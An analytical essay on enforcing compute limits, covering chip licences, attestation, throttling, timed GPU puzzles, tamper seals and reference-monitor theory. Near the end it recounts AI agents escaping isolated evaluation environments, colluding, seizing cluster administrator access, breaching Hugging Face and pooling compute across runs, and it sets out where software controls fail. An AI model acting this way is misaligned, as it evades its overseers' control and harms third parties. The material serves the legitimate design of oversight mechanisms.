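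A valid signature shows that nobody altered the reading after the chip signed it, but not that the counter was right or that nobody had reset it beforehand. Firmware can access the existing counters because engineers built them for debugging, and Ansari considers this the weakest of the three designs against a hostile owner. A regulator would also need a list of every chip the owner has, since a chip that never reports produces no false reading to detect.

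| Design | What it can limit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | Running time or operations of each chip | The chip stops without anyone's help | Doesn't show which model the work went into |
| FlexHEG | Operations behind each result | Traces work across chips | Needs new components and a secure enclosure |
| Signed counters | Operations of each chip | Uses counters that already exist | An owner may be able to alter the counter |

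Ansari recommends signed counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud providers cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements.

### What attestation proves

NVIDIA's H100 supports attestation, so some of the hardware for signed reports already exists. NVIDIA builds a secret key into each chip. At start-up the chip checks that its firmware carries NVIDIA's signature, and it can then sign a report on its firmware and settings. A verifier who trusts NVIDIA can use the report to confirm that the chip is genuine and to see which firmware and settings it is running.

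Attestation supports confidential computing, which keeps a workload's code and data secret from the operator of the machine. The GPU and the main processor set up a protected area called a trusted execution environment, and the customer sends data only after checking the attestation report. The report proves that the workload started in a protected environment, but Monfared and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee any accounting of the resources the workload then uses.

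Suppose two data centres each have 64 H100s with the same firmware and settings. One runs them for an hour and the other for 72 hours. Their attestation reports could be identical apart from the chips' identities. To prove how much compute a job used, the owner would have to run an attested program that counts operations, keep it running for the whole job, and show that no other chips contributed.

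Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, are working on part of this. Petrie and Aarne describe how EQTY Lab's system uses the keys in the processors to sign a record of the software a machine loads, and then of the code and data that follow. An auditor with detailed logs can check them against these signatures. But the developer can still run other training on software that keeps no record, so the method can verify declared work without ruling out undeclared work.

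Its scale and security are also in doubt. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, NVIDIA's early version covered only a single machine, while a frontier training run uses thousands. Monfared and colleagues cite researchers who broke the protection at low cost, and NVIDIA says that it doesn't defend against advanced physical attacks. A customer who trusts the cloud company's staff not to open the servers may accept that risk. A regulator has less reason to trust the owner, who would benefit from an attack and has the chips in its own building.

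### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Shutting down a chip also stops any permitted work it is doing. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes slowing AI work by restricting the chip's memory system. Ma, Forzani and colleagues at Princeton simulated an A100 GPU running language models. They tested reading a prompt and writing an answer separately because a model reads many tokens at once but writes one at a time, and so uses the chip differently in each phase.

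Two of the four controls restrict how quickly data comes out of memory. One slows responses from the L2 cache, the fast memory that the whole GPU shares, and the other limits access to the smaller memory inside each core. Of the remaining two, one shrinks the L2 cache and the other adds a delay to every request it receives. The table shows the loss of speed when each resource falls to one-eighth of its original level or the delay rises eightfold.

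| Control | Loss while reading the prompt | Loss while writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Delay of the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Response rate of the L2 cache | 66% | 19% |
| Access to memory inside each core | 63% | 17% |

No single control slows both phases strongly, so a system meant to slow all AI use has to combine them. Each control needs little extra hardware, at most about 10,000 one-bit storage elements. In tests on six other kinds of program, such as graphics and scientific computing, most slowed down much less than the language models did.

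The chip reached a new steady speed within about 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles for the three controls where Ma and Forzani could measure this. Shrinking the cache took longest, because the chip keeps using data already there until new data replaces it. At the A100's 1,410 megahertz, 80,000 cycles last about 57 microseconds, which is negligible next to the delays in metering and deciding. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds, nearly a thousand times too long.)

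Throttling slows work without limiting the total. With an 80 percent slowdown, a job that needs 30 days takes 150 and can still finish. At the 1 percent speed in the licensing proposal, it would take more than eight years. The simulation covered only inference on one older GPU, so the effect on training is unknown. Ma and Forzani leave it to others to detect when a chip should slow down. They assume that neither an AI system nor a person can alter the circuits, and that the signal to slow down comes from a trusted source with a valid signature. These assumptions set aside most of the difficulty of binding an owner, so throttling can carry out a limit but can't replace the licence or meter that determines when to apply it.

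### Testing a GPU with timed puzzles

Monfared and colleagues looked for a way to check on a GPU without trusting its counters, its firmware or the machine it sits in. A verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. If the GPU is busy with other work, the answer should take longer.

Researchers built three puzzles that measure different kinds of processing: a search by trial and error, a chain of calculations that can't run in parallel, and large matrix multiplications like those in AI models. In tests on a T4 and an H100, running a language model at the same time delayed the puzzle answers, and larger models usually caused longer delays. But the puzzles must run continuously, which uses power and slows legitimate work.

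The fourth test checks what is in the GPU's memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data, then asks at unpredictable times for a calculation that needs all of it. If the owner has moved the data to the machine's ordinary memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. In 550 measurements, this delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, enough to detect easily. When the researchers ran a model with 72 billion parameters, part of the random data no longer fitted on the GPU, and the answer came late.

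This test hardly slows the processor, but it takes up three-quarters of an 80-gigabyte H100's memory. That makes it most useful for checking that a GPU the owner has declared idle isn't running a large AI model. None of the four tests adds up the operations in a training run, and none can tell prohibited work from permitted work that needs the same resources. The fingerprint that Monfared and colleagues propose identifies a GPU's model, not the individual chip, so an owner could have another GPU of the same model answer the puzzle. The researchers don't report how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss real use, so a regulator couldn't yet base a penalty on their results.

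### How close these designs are to use

Ansari's taxonomy sorts 20 mechanisms by purpose and rates how ready each one is, based on published research. The ratings are Ansari's judgement alone, and he chose the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The table lists the mechanisms that matter most for compute limits.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud usage records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspections |
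| Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Attestation that builds on existing commercial chips |
| Requires R&D: plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, FlexHEG, off-switches, attestation that can withstand a state |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties have signed |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. Petrie and Aarne estimate a similar 3.7 to 7.9 years for hardware built into the GPU, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. They think new firmware or added components could be ready in two to four years if these turn out to be easy to fit.

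Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready by 2027, in time for a wave of new data centres. Ansari's ratings from April 2026 make that look unlikely. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power, which is a small part of the full design. For the next few years at least, the EU's threshold will probably still depend on what developers report, with inspections and cloud records as the available checks.

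### When evidence of tampering is enough

No known enclosure is certain to keep out a government with a specialised laboratory, but Ansari argues that a chip enclosure doesn't have to. It could instead show whether someone has opened it, like the seals that inspectors of nuclear materials use on containers. An owner who breaks into one chip gains little, because a frontier model needs a great many chips.

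Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and wants to train a 10²⁵ FLOP model in secret within a year. At 40 percent utilisation this takes about 800 chips, or 0.8 percent of the total. If inspectors pick 400 chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the altered ones is

1 − (1 − 0.008)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

If inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, the chance of discovery is still about 80 percent. The calculation assumes that they have a complete list of chips and that the owner can't restore or hide the altered ones before the inspectors arrive.

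The threat also depends on the owner. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid fees or reporting to look for software flaws, which signed firmware can largely address. Well-funded groups might measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic signals to extract its secrets, and an enclosure makes this harder. States could open individual chips in a laboratory, but opening thousands would be too expensive. Ansari worries more about a state inserting a hidden flaw during design or manufacturing, because the flaw would be in every chip and the seals would remain intact. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design so each side can compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips.

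Tamper evidence deters only an owner who fears discovery. A government that has decided to leave a treaty can break the seals openly and start training the same day. To prevent that, the enclosure would have to permanently disable the chip when it detects an intrusion, for example by applying a damaging voltage. Such an enclosure needs sensors and a battery that keep working when the power is off, and a false alarm would destroy an expensive chip.

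Even a simple seal creates practical problems. The enclosure has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a B200. Technicians also need to replace failed parts, and each repair is a chance to tamper. Sealing a whole rack is easier than sealing each GPU, but one breach then exposes every GPU inside. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers might accept 1 to 2 percent in extra cost ordinarily and about 5 percent if regulation required it. The actual cost is unknown because nobody has built the system at scale.

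### Who holds the keys

Under a licence system, a government that holds the key used to issue licences can stop another country's data centres by refusing to renew their licences. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist this, since the companies that design and make advanced chips are concentrated in a few states. Anyone who steals the key can issue unlimited licences, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* stresses secure key management.

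Petrie and Aarne propose that a chip accept a change to its rules only if a set number of parties have signed it. The same method could apply to licences. Suppose five governments hold keys and a licence needs three signatures. It would then take three governments to stop the chips by refusing to sign, or to license a prohibited run by colluding. If a licence needed all five signatures, collusion would be harder, but any one government could stop every chip by not signing. If it needed only one, any single government, or anyone who stole a key, could license unlimited use.

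Another safeguard is a minimum speed that no one can take away, so that hospitals and businesses can keep using their chips during a dispute. The level is hard to choose, because too high a minimum lets owners carry on training without a licence and too low a one offers little protection. Petrie and Aarne also point out that if researchers later found a security flaw in this basic mode, nobody could repair it without the chip owners' cooperation.

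## What the limits guarantee against an uncooperative system

Computer security researchers have long asked whether a control holds against someone trying to defeat it. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that no commercial system could safely allow this, because a hostile user who could write programs might take over the operating system. It recommended building systems around a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do.

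Anderson requires the checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, to check every access (complete mediation), and to be small enough to analyse and test completely. Honeywell's operating system GCOS III failed all three requirements. Testers had broken into it, and most of it ran with the memory check suspended, even when it was acting for a user. It also had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse fully.

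The Linux kernel, which enforces the processor and memory limits on most AI servers, has tens of millions of lines of code. People therefore trust those limits because of long experience with them rather than a complete analysis of the code. A budget ledger can be far smaller, like Khan's four-line counter. If the operator keeps the ledger separate from other software, its small size makes it easier to check.

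### Why stopping a workload can enforce a total

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps a program has taken and the one it is about to take, and can respond only by stopping the program. Such a rule has to meet three conditions:

1. The monitor can judge each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
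2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing the program does later can repair it.
3. Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Schneider calls rules of this kind safety properties, in the technical sense that some specified bad thing never happens. A cumulative budget is one of them. If the steps of a workload cost c₁, c₂ and so on, and the budget is B, the rule is

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B, for every n

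No step uses a negative amount of compute, so the total can't fall. If the total exceeds the limit B, one step took it over, and a monitor that refuses that step prevents the violation. Suppose a team has used 4,990 of its 5,000 GPU-hours and its next step would use 16. The total would be 5,006, so the monitor stops the workload at 4,990.

The monitor needs to store only the total FLOP used so far, but that number has to fit in its memory. A common 64-bit counter can hold values up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If it counted single operations, one H100 running at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak would fill it in 13 hours, and the count would restart from zero. The monitor therefore has to count in larger units or use a larger counter.

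A monitor can also enforce a budget by applying a stricter rule, as when a ledger reserves more than a call will use. Schneider notes that a stricter rule also stops some acceptable runs. In the extreme case it stops every run, so the budget is never exceeded but no work gets done.

Stopping a program can enforce a maximum but not a minimum. Suppose a cluster's operator promises that every team will eventually get its GPUs. That promise is never clearly broken, because the GPUs could still arrive however long a team has waited. A promise of GPUs within an hour is clearly broken if the hour passes without them, but stopping a program still can't enforce it, because the hour passes whether or not the program is running.

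*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce "no login within three minutes of a failure" by refusing logins, but it can't enforce "deliver within three minutes of a request" because it can't stop the time from running out.

GPU-hours also build up with time, so a job that holds 64 GPUs adds 64 GPU-hours every hour, whatever its program does. The operator can still enforce the budget by taking the GPUs away before the budget runs out. If the operator can't reach the machine, or the meter reports use only afterwards, the monitor can detect the violation but not prevent it.

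### Why totals cannot establish purpose

A monitor that measures only total GPU-hours cannot enforce a rule such as "Use these GPUs only for the approved project." If one team uses 4,608 GPU-hours on the medical imaging model its grant was for, and another uses 4,608 on an unapproved language model, the monitor must either allow both jobs or stop both. ROME's mining also fitted within its training allocation.

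More detailed readings can separate these two jobs, as workload classifiers do with some error. But sometimes a job's purpose can't be determined from its computation. For example, a team might run an approved safety test on a model and later use the results to improve an unapproved product. The GPUs would do the same work as in an honest test, and the misuse would begin only after the job had ended.

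Schneider's analysis of information flow rules, which govern what someone can learn by watching a program, offers a parallel. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. A single run can't show that, so these rules fail the first of the three conditions. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent leaks instead enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding a program from sending any message after it reads a file.

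An operator can treat purpose similarly, by limiting a job to approved programs, data and network addresses. Each violation is then a particular act that a monitor can refuse. But these rules are only a rough substitute for purpose, because an approved training program may be able to train many different models on approved data. The rules also need complete definitions. In Schneider's example, a rule about sending messages has to cover all the ways a program may send one, including obscure ones. A rule against outside connections likewise has to cover every way to connect.

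### Four conditions for a hard guarantee

A compute limit holds against an uncooperative workload if the monitor checks every action that uses compute, the workload can't alter the ledger or the limit, the monitor's estimate of each action's compute use is never too low, and the workload can't block the monitor from stopping it. Schneider assumes all of these except the estimate for any monitor. A compute budget also requires the estimate, because the monitor has to know how much compute a step could use before allowing it.

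Complete mediation means that every request for compute is checked. As evidence of this, an operator can list every route by which the workload could obtain compute, such as the scheduler, a direct login, a cloud key or a paid model service, with the check on each. The operator can also compare the ledger with suppliers' bills. If a bill exceeds the ledger, the list missed a route. A matching bill is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because it doesn't cover machines that somebody else pays for.

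Exceptions also belong on the list. Under Anderson's rule, any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. Zhang documents one such exception in Agent libOS, a read-only inspection of a code repository that runs before the system has established the agent's permission.

Tests alone can't prove that the list is complete. Up to 1972, teams that the US government hired to break into its computers had always succeeded, and Anderson pointed out that a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown. Zhang's main evaluation recorded no unauthorised effects in 119 cases. Even if those cases were a random sample of agents' actions, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.5 percent, and a hostile agent doesn't choose its actions at random.

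If mediation fails, the limit still covers the routes that pass through the check, but the workload's total use is unlimited unless someone else controls the route that bypasses it. For example, a cloud provider's cap on the account would restrict what an agent could rent with a key the operator had overlooked.

The evidence that a workload cannot alter its ledger or limit is a record of which accounts can write to either one, along with a test in which the workload's own account tries to change them and fails. A copy of the ledger kept under different administrators makes later changes visible. Zhang treats anyone with direct access to the database as trusted, because that person could rewrite the records. Agent libOS never accepts a record as permission, so an agent can't use the log entry for one approved action to authorise another.

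If this condition fails, the monitor keeps working correctly but uses a false total. The operator may be able to reconstruct the correct total from bills, scheduler records and power readings, but only after the workload has used the compute.

**A sound upper estimate before each action.** Past calls provide some evidence that the ledger reserves enough. If none of 3,000 calls used more compute than the ledger had reserved for it, the true rate of underestimates is probably below one in 1,000, provided that future calls resemble past ones. But an uncooperative agent can look for unusual calls that exceed their estimates. The operator therefore also needs a mechanism that stops a call from exceeding its reservation, such as a time limit that the scheduler enforces or an output limit that the provider enforces.

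A bad estimate often does little damage, because the ledger records the true cost when the call ends. If 20 calls are in progress and each can cost up to 60 cents more than its reservation, spending can exceed the budget by at most $12 before the ledger records the excess. That bound no longer holds if the provider underreports the cost or if nothing limits the excess on each call.

One guarantee is that the workload cannot block a stop. An operator can test this by running a harmless program that ignores requests to finish, then measuring the time from the stop command to the release of its GPUs. The test should include a machine that has lost its network connection, since a command sent over the network won't reach it, though cutting the power might still stop the program.

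Stopping the agent's own process may not be enough, because any cloud machine it has rented or job it has started elsewhere keeps running. The operator has to cancel that work separately and revoke any keys the agent could use to start more. If the stop fails, overshoot grows for as long as the work continues.

Researchers find flaws in container and driver isolation from time to time, so even an operator who meets all four conditions today has to keep that software up to date and repeat the tests.

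### Which controls bind which party

A control is advisory for a party that can ignore or change it, so the same quota can bind an agent but be advisory for the company that runs the cluster.

| Party | Controls that still bind it | Controls that become advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty workload | Almost any enforced limit, even a counter inside its own program | Alerts; a budget that an agent is only told |
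| Uncooperative workload | Kernel limits, hardware partitions, quotas it can't edit, a gateway that holds the keys | Limits inside its own process, checks it has to call, its own usage reports |
| Tenant | The provider's quotas, spending caps and usage records | Quotas in a cluster the tenant administers, its stated purpose, per-account limits if it can open more accounts |
| Operator | Its cloud provider's limits if it rents machines, outside inspections, limits in chips once these exist | Every quota, kernel limit, meter and log on machines it owns |

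Many companies belong in two rows because a firm that rents GPUs is both the operator for its own staff and agents and a tenant of the cloud provider. Its internal quotas protect its teams from each other, but the provider's records give an outsider better evidence than the firm's own of whether the firm as a whole stayed within a limit.

An agent can also move to a lower row of the table if it obtains its owner's cloud keys or administrator rights on the cluster. An operator should therefore choose controls based on the access an agent might obtain as well as the access it has. For example, if the agent can read a key to the whole cloud account, the operator should rely on the limits that bind a tenant.

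### Compute obtained elsewhere

A limit on a cluster applies only to that cluster's machines, and the workload may be able to use others. Even when one operator runs all the clusters, a limit on total use must be divided among them unless they communicate. Schneider shows that several monitors running side by side enforce all of their separate rules at once, so four clusters that each enforce a limit of 1,250 GPU-hours hold a workload to 5,000 in total without communicating. If each cluster enforced the full 5,000 by itself, the workload could use 20,000.

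Compute limits are harder to enforce on machines that belong to someone else. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents under evaluation in July 2026 got out of their isolated environments and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were in contact, and about 700 of them joined the attack. A quota on OpenAI's cluster could not have counted or limited the work the agents did on Hugging Face's machines.

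To prevent this kind of use, the operator has to control network connections and credentials. A compute budget helps only indirectly, by limiting how long an agent can run and look for a way out.

OpenAI also reports that the agents pooled computing power from separate runs. Suppose an operator gives each of 700 agents ten GPU-hours so that no task receives more than that. If the agents work together, one task can receive 7,000 GPU-hours while every agent stays within its budget. The operator's total is still correct, but the per-task limit has failed. To restore it, the operator has to keep the agents from communicating or add up use by task, and the second method works only if someone can tell which task each agent is working on.

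### Slow accumulation within the limit

A workload can also accumulate a large amount of compute without exceeding its rate cap if it has no cumulative budget. A cap of eight H100s allows about 10²³ FLOP in a year at 40 percent of the 16-bit peak, 15 times as much as the example job of 64 GPUs for 72 hours.

A budget that renews has the same effect. With 5,000 GPU-hours a month, a team can save a partly trained model at the end of each month and continue training it the next. After a year, 60,000 GPU-hours have gone into one model, although no month's record shows more than 5,000.

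The monitor works correctly in both cases, but its rule applies only to the present moment or the current month, and it doesn't count earlier usage. Limiting a project over its whole life requires a second total in the ledger that never resets, with Slurm's decay of past usage turned off for that total. The project must also keep the same identity in the ledger, or it could start again from zero under a new name. The FlexHEG design for chips would go further by attaching the count to the model itself.

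An ordinary research group that trains many unrelated small models would eventually exhaust a lifetime total without having built anything large. An operator could instead review a project each time it renews its budget and ask whether the new work continues from an earlier model.

### More capability from the same compute

Even a limit that covers every machine and never resets restricts only the amount of computation. A developer can do more with the same amount as training methods, data and models improve.

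The effect is large if it continues for several years, but its size depends on the rate. Suppose the compute needed for a given result halves every year. After three years, 5,000 GPU-hours would achieve what 40,000 achieve today. If the halving took two years, the figure would be about 14,000, and if it took eight months, about 113,000. These rates are illustrative. The real rate is hard to measure because better methods, better data and larger budgets tend to arrive together, and it may differ between tasks.

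Lu and colleagues provide one example of such a gain. They trained a small model on measured experimental results until its research ideas matched those of leading models on the median test problem. The gain applies only to generating ideas, because a leading model still had to carry them out. The training also took compute, but a developer only has to train the small model once and can then use it many times.

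The same trend weakens controls that slow a chip down. Ma and Forzani argue that throttling forces an AI system either to take longer over the same work or to switch to a weaker model. If small models keep improving, the system will lose less capability by switching each year.

An operator concerned only with cost can ignore gains in algorithmic efficiency, since 5,000 GPU-hours still occupy the same number of GPUs for the same time. But a regulator that uses FLOP as a stand-in for dangerous capability has to account for them. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every year, a threshold would have to fall to an eighth of its original level after three years to keep out the same models. The lower threshold would cover many more developers, including some whose models are far behind the leading ones. The alternative is to test what models can do and use the compute figure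 only to decide which models to test.

### Whether the limit has to be in hardware

Ma and Forzani argue that software controls on AI agents are not enough. An agent needs broad permissions to be useful, and it runs on the same software as the controls meant to restrict it. Ordinary access control assumes that an accountable person started each process for a purpose of their own, but an agent may pursue something its honest user never intended. They therefore want circuits that no software can reach to enforce the final limit.

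The events of July 2026 give this argument some support. OpenAI reports that its agents gained administrator access to one of its Kubernetes clusters. An administrator can normally change any quota in the cluster, so limits stored there would no longer have been reliable.

The same incident supports the opposite view, that well-configured software is enough if the operator keeps it separate from the agent. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards from its public products to these evaluations. In later tests, running the models with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions reduced their tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It plans stronger isolation, tighter network controls, closer monitoring and better-aligned models, but no new limits in chips.

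These figures warrant caution because they come from OpenAI, the company whose controls failed, and it improved its monitors knowing what the agents had done. Making attacks less frequent also doesn't limit what an attack can achieve, and with tens of thousands of agents running, even a rare failure may occur.

Software limits differ in how easily an agent can reach them, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as equally exposed. Ma and Forzani's argument is strong against a counter in the agent's own process, weaker but still serious against a quota in a cluster the agent may administer, and much weaker against a spending cap at a cloud provider. To change that cap, the agent would need credentials that its operator can withhold, or it would have to break into the provider.

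Separation is an old idea too. Anderson's panel considered giving each user a separate virtual machine, with a small control program dividing the hardware among the machines. An operator can do something similar by running agents on their own virtual machines and keeping the ledger and the stop command on another machine with different credentials.

Hardware limits have weaknesses too. Throttling needs a signal to start it, and if that signal comes from an ordinary server, an agent that takes over the server may be able to withhold it. A limit built into an operator's chips also has no effect on computers elsewhere, so it would not have protected Hugging Face.

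Separated software backed by a provider's cap is the better choice for a university or company that wants to control its own spending. These operators want the limit to work, they can buy the parts today, and the cap limits the loss on that account if their own ledger fails. The case for hardware is strongest when the limit is meant to constrain the owner of the machines, because separating the software doesn't help if the owner controls all of it.

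A laboratory that tests agents able to take over a cluster falls between these cases. It can't wait for chips that may take years to arrive, so it needs a way to stop the machines without relying on the cluster's own software. It could keep the power controls on a separate network that the cluster can't reach, and regularly test that staff can shut the machines down from there.
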